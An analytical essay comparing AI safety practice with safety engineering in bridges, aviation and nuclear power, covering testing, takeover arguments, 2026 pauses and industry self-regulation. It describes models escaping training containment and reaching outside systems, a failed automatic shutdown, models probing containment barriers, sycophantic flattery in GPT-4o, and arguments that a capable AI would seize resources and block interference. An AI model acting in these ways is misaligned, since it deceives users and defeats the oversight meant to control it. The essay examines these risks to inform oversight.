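AI developers have a great advantage over engineers who test flight software. Those engineers can rarely run more than a few copies of a system, while an AI company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once. If each trial takes a minute and 10,000 copies run in parallel, 300 million trials take about three weeks. That many trials without a failure would support a claim that the model fails no more than once in 100 million requests. Developers can also forecast how often some rare replies will occur from the probabilities of more common ones.

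Running enough trials is therefore less of an obstacle than making them relevant. Tests can bound fairly well how often a model gives a dangerous answer to a familiar kind of request, such as one for help with a poison. They can't yet do the same for a model that works alone for days on a company's computers, because nobody knows which situations it will meet or whether it will behave the same way in a test as in actual use.

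### How large the harm could be

The historical record is little help in estimating how large the danger from AI is. Most of the disasters that critics cite were local, and leaded petrol and CFCs, which spread around the world, did their damage slowly. Bridges and reactors also don't pursue goals, as an AI system might. Anyone who thinks AI could cause a far worse disaster has to argue for it on other grounds.

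AI could cause a lot of harm in total without any single disaster. If AI models seriously injured one user in a million each year, a billion users would suffer about 1,000 serious injuries a year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the most extreme view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and cannot tell from the numbers what aims the model will have. The two expect those aims to differ from the intended ones. A machine much more capable than people would then have reason to take the resources it needed and stop anyone from interfering.

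They argue that trial and error fails here because engineers can practise only on machines too weak to kill everyone. The methods must then work the first time on a machine strong enough to do so, because a failure would leave nobody alive to investigate it. A space probe must likewise work after it is beyond a mechanic's reach.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a sharp step between machines that cannot take over and machines that can. If ability grows gradually, some models should misbehave in alarming but survivable ways first, and engineers can learn from those. Several models did so in 2026, which is evidence against the first failure coming without warning. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that engineers fix the faults they notice, leaving the ones that don't show in weak models. This reply deserves to be taken seriously, because the same mechanism makes a much-repaired system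 do better in tests than in use. But it shows only that a fatal first failure is possible, and they claim in their title that it is nearly certain.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow a much more ordinary course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and the still slower process by which people and institutions change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the labour. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly too, especially where mistakes can kill, and that societies will have time to adapt. They would put less effort into preventing dangerous AI from existing and more into helping societies withstand it.

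Driverless cars support the theory that AI will be adopted slowly, since Google started its project 11 years before the public could ride without a driver. But the theory fits AI companies badly, because they adopt their own models almost at once. METR thinks most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic probably comes from AI helping with the research. Slow public adoption also offers no protection from a model that causes trouble before anyone outside the company has used it.

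Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk altogether and think it draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems, where software, staff, incentives and procedures interact. They may be right about attention, but in their own discipline, safety engineering, engineers are supposed to list hazards before any loss has occurred. If a hazard is speculative, they should estimate it cautiously rather than leave it off the list.

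### Pauses and safety cases

AI developers sometimes hold back a model or pause training, so the claim that they release their models anyway is too simple. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026, and OpenAI interrupted training twice that year. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and kept its largest planned run on hold. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Before each of OpenAI's pauses, models in training or testing had got out of their restricted environments and reached outside systems.

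OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's slowdown in August to the incident that summer and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI went further in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It promised to resume training only after validating its fixes and attacking them in more tests, and it abandoned the model involved in favour of a new training run.

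By November OpenAI had changed its procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that the company's strongest models continually attack the containment, and that staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release.

OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, as operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings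 new complexity. Under the proposal, training would continue on the basis of documents that fall short of the standard OpenAI hopes to reach.

OpenAI paused only after something had gone wrong, and decided for itself when it had fixed the problem. Boeing could not make that decision for the 737 MAX, which American regulators grounded for 20 months. Still, by stopping its most valuable work for eleven days, OpenAI behaved quite differently from AECL, which kept telling hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

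The incidents also show that the critics' argument should not be framed around release. The models reached outside systems before they were released, whereas a bridge poses no danger to the public until it opens. Castle Bravo, a nuclear test that was itself the accident, is a closer precedent than any bridge. A company that measured safety only just before release would be measuring it too late.

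Whether this counts as hubris depends on what the developers claim. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that treated extinction from AI as a risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. They acknowledged the danger publicly instead of citing a perfect record as proof of safety. Their position is closer to a disclosed gamble, except that nobody knows the odds and most of the people exposed never agreed to the risk. Lack of consent is therefore a stronger objection to AI developers than hubris.

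Anthropic's overall rating of "low" had reasonable support in July because the models' abilities were limited. But its claim that undiscovered severe misalignment was "very unlikely" seems to have gone beyond the evidence, if METR's reviewers were right that the report could not confidently rule misalignment out.

### Learning by release

Developers also argue that releasing AI systems helps make them safer, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". He argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand and regulate AI, and lets society work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI also argues that it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so it has to learn some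 of them from real use.

The alternative would be to keep building in private and then release a very powerful system all at once, to a society with no experience of weaker ones. Altman accepted that the balance could shift, and wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if releases began to empower malicious people or speed up an unsafe race.

OpenAI unintentionally tested this approach on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed bad ideas, and could encourage anger or impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users complained at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

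In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had happened. It had begun training the model partly on whether users gave replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which weakened another part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

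The testers were in much the same position as Roger Boisjoly on the night before the *Challenger* launch. They were worried but had no numbers to support their concern, while the people who wanted to go ahead did have numbers. Going ahead was a mild kind of hubris, because the testers' warning was vaguer than Boisjoly's. The numbers also measured the wrong thing. A trial that measures whether people like a model cannot detect flattery, because people like flattery, and a larger trial would only have measured their liking more precisely.

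On the favourable side, the public found the fault within days, and OpenAI could undo it in about another day. No carmaker has recalled a product from 500 million people that quickly. OpenAI also added sycophancy to its pre-release checks, which benefited later users.

The GPT-4o update was easy to catch because it made the model so agreeable. Had the model been only slightly too agreeable, the problem might have gone unnoticed for months, and some people claim that earlier versions already had this problem. The parents of a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide two weeks before the update have sued OpenAI, alleging that long conversations with the model encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the parents are right, the model was already causing harm before the update, and withdrawing the update did not end the danger.

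Iterative deployment works best for faults that many people notice quickly and that stop when the developer withdraws the model. The harms of leaded petrol were not of this kind. Withdrawal also gets harder with time. A small version of the Collingridge dilemma appeared in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model about 15 months after GPT-4o's first release. Some users had become so attached to GPT-4o that they protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

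### What bridges and aircraft can teach

Kroll and colleagues argue that engineers can build on what is already known about safety when they work on AI. They say that common practices such as scoring models on benchmarks or training them to behave well improve one component, while safety is a property of the whole system of people, machines and organisations. They recommend making senior staff responsible for safety, keeping clear records of who required what, and rewarding habitual sceptics.

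Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She objects to treating a model's agreement with human values as the same thing as safety. She proposes that developers borrow a concept from driverless cars, the operational design domain, a written definition of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Waymo's covers particular streets in particular cities, so its engineers know what to test.

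A general-purpose chatbot has no such boundary. The same model may write a wedding speech, revise a hospital's software and advise someone in despair in the same minute. Under Khlaaf's approach, a developer would have to assess each use separately and could make no claim about unassessed uses. Developers would lose much of what makes the product valuable. Her requirement is reasonable for a hospital or a power station, where an operator can define the use.

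OpenAI's response to its September incident supports the case for established engineering. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and according to TechSpot the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central stopping system the company then built. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts the output if the system itself breaks down, a principle railway engineers have used in designing brakes since the nineteenth century.

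Established methods fit less well when the component is itself good at finding gaps, as a stuck valve is not. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that, before resuming frontier training, the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and that they found further ways through. This problem is closer to computer security, where defenders expect an intelligent opponent, than to the analysis of pumps and pipes.

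Other differences from bridges and aircraft are just as important, and they do not all point the same way.

| Difference | Makes AI safer | Makes AI more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | A company can replace a model on its own servers in hours | Nobody can recall a model whose files the public has downloaded |
| Pace of change | Developers can correct known faults in the next version | The old service record may not apply to the new version |
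| Range of use | Wide use reveals common faults quickly | Nobody can list the conditions to test |
| Identical copies | Testers can run thousands at once and replay a failure | One fault reaches every user at the same time |
| Theory | Researchers can examine and alter a model's internal workings | No theory predicts how a new model will behave |

The rapid pace of change in AI is the biggest weakness in the comparison with aviation, which relies on stable designs. Frontier models are used heavily, but a company may replace its leading model every few months. If a harm takes a year to appear, hardly anyone will probably still be using the model that caused it when investigators identify it. They could still learn something about its successors, since developers tend to keep much of the training method, but they would have to show which faults had carried over.

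Anthropic's first argument against undiscovered misalignment is that earlier models had not shown it, which assumes continuity between models. The argument would be good for a new version of an old jet engine, but it is weaker for a model with new abilities because, as Anthropic itself has warned, change can be sudden.

The lack of a theory that predicts how AI models will behave makes this worse. Moisseiff's theory left out the motion that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, but it correctly predicted how a deck would bend under traffic. AI researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add data and computing power, but they cannot derive from this whether the model will flatter people or search for a way out of a test environment. Developers who double the computing power learn only afterwards how the model's behavior has changed, whereas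 a bridge engineer who doubles a span at least knows in advance which forces will grow.

### Do AI companies drift like NASA?

The history of *Challenger* suggests that knowing about a danger is not enough to avert it. Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms that let organisations drift towards disaster, and think all four are present in AI companies.

| Mechanism | Past example | Counterpart in AI |
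|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Flights that survived damaged seals | Good test scores and releases without a catastrophe |
| Structural secrecy | Faults that operators at Three Mile Island handled informally | Safety findings that do not reach those who decide on release |
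| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA | Companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

Production pressure and self-regulation are easy to document. Structural secrecy has weaker support, since it rests largely on the public statements of researchers who left because they thought their employers put products first, and who are not a random sample of staff. There is also some evidence against the erosion of oversight. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their own companies. Oversight of this kind hardly existed a few years earlier, so it can't have eroded much, though it is still voluntary.

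Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", because a company that keeps revising its safety policy may be learning rather than drifting. They propose checking whether the revisions follow new information about safety, as they should if the company is learning, or follow competitors' moves and become more permissive, as they should if it is drifting.

OpenAI's changes between August and November 2026 look like learning, because they followed incidents and made its rules stricter. Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in February 2026 looks more like drift. The company gave up a commitment to stop or slow down unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This reasoning may be sound, since a pause by the most careful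 company might leave the lead to a less careful one. But every competitor can say the same about the others, and NASA's managers also had reasons for each waiver. Two revisions are far too few to test the idea. A test would require a dated record of every change at every large company.

Barkett and colleagues propose that a model advance from one stage of release to the next only when there is positive evidence that it is safe, and that the people who can halt it be independent of the people who want to ship it. Neither remedy depends on proving drift. OpenAI's new reviews meet the first condition if the reviewers ask for evidence of safety, rather than for proof of danger as Marshall's officials did with Thiokol. The second condition requires no money but considerably limits managers' freedom.

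### Calls to slow down

Some developers now argue for going more slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that development should slow so that safeguards could catch up. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to granting this access at once.

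In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors. METR has too few staff, many of whom know people at AI companies socially, and it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access, while a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR discloses the social ties itself, and its published criticism of Anthropic suggests that they have not silenced it. Its dependence on Anthropic's permission is a more serious problem, because the disputes that might lead Anthropic to withdraw access are the ones in which the public would most need an evaluator.

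Others doubt that Anthropic means what it says. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the commitments Anthropic dropped in February. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they agree more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do instead.

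Amodei had already answered a similar attack in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his reply to Nathan Calvin, who had criticized the company's enormous purchases of computing power, its spending on faster AI research and the February change. Amodei admitted some mistakes but defended a "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly raises the standard for everyone. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He cited costly decisions as evidence of good faith, including backing California's AI safety law, filtering biological information very strictly and delaying Mythos.

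These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but they don't show that the theory is right. The theory is that competitors will copy the leader's precautions, and that this will reduce the danger by more than the leader's own progress increases it. In February, Anthropic instead cited its competitors' speed as a reason to loosen its own policy. In September, Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down, which is the kind of influence Amodei hopes to have. Within days, subscribers to several chatbots had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.
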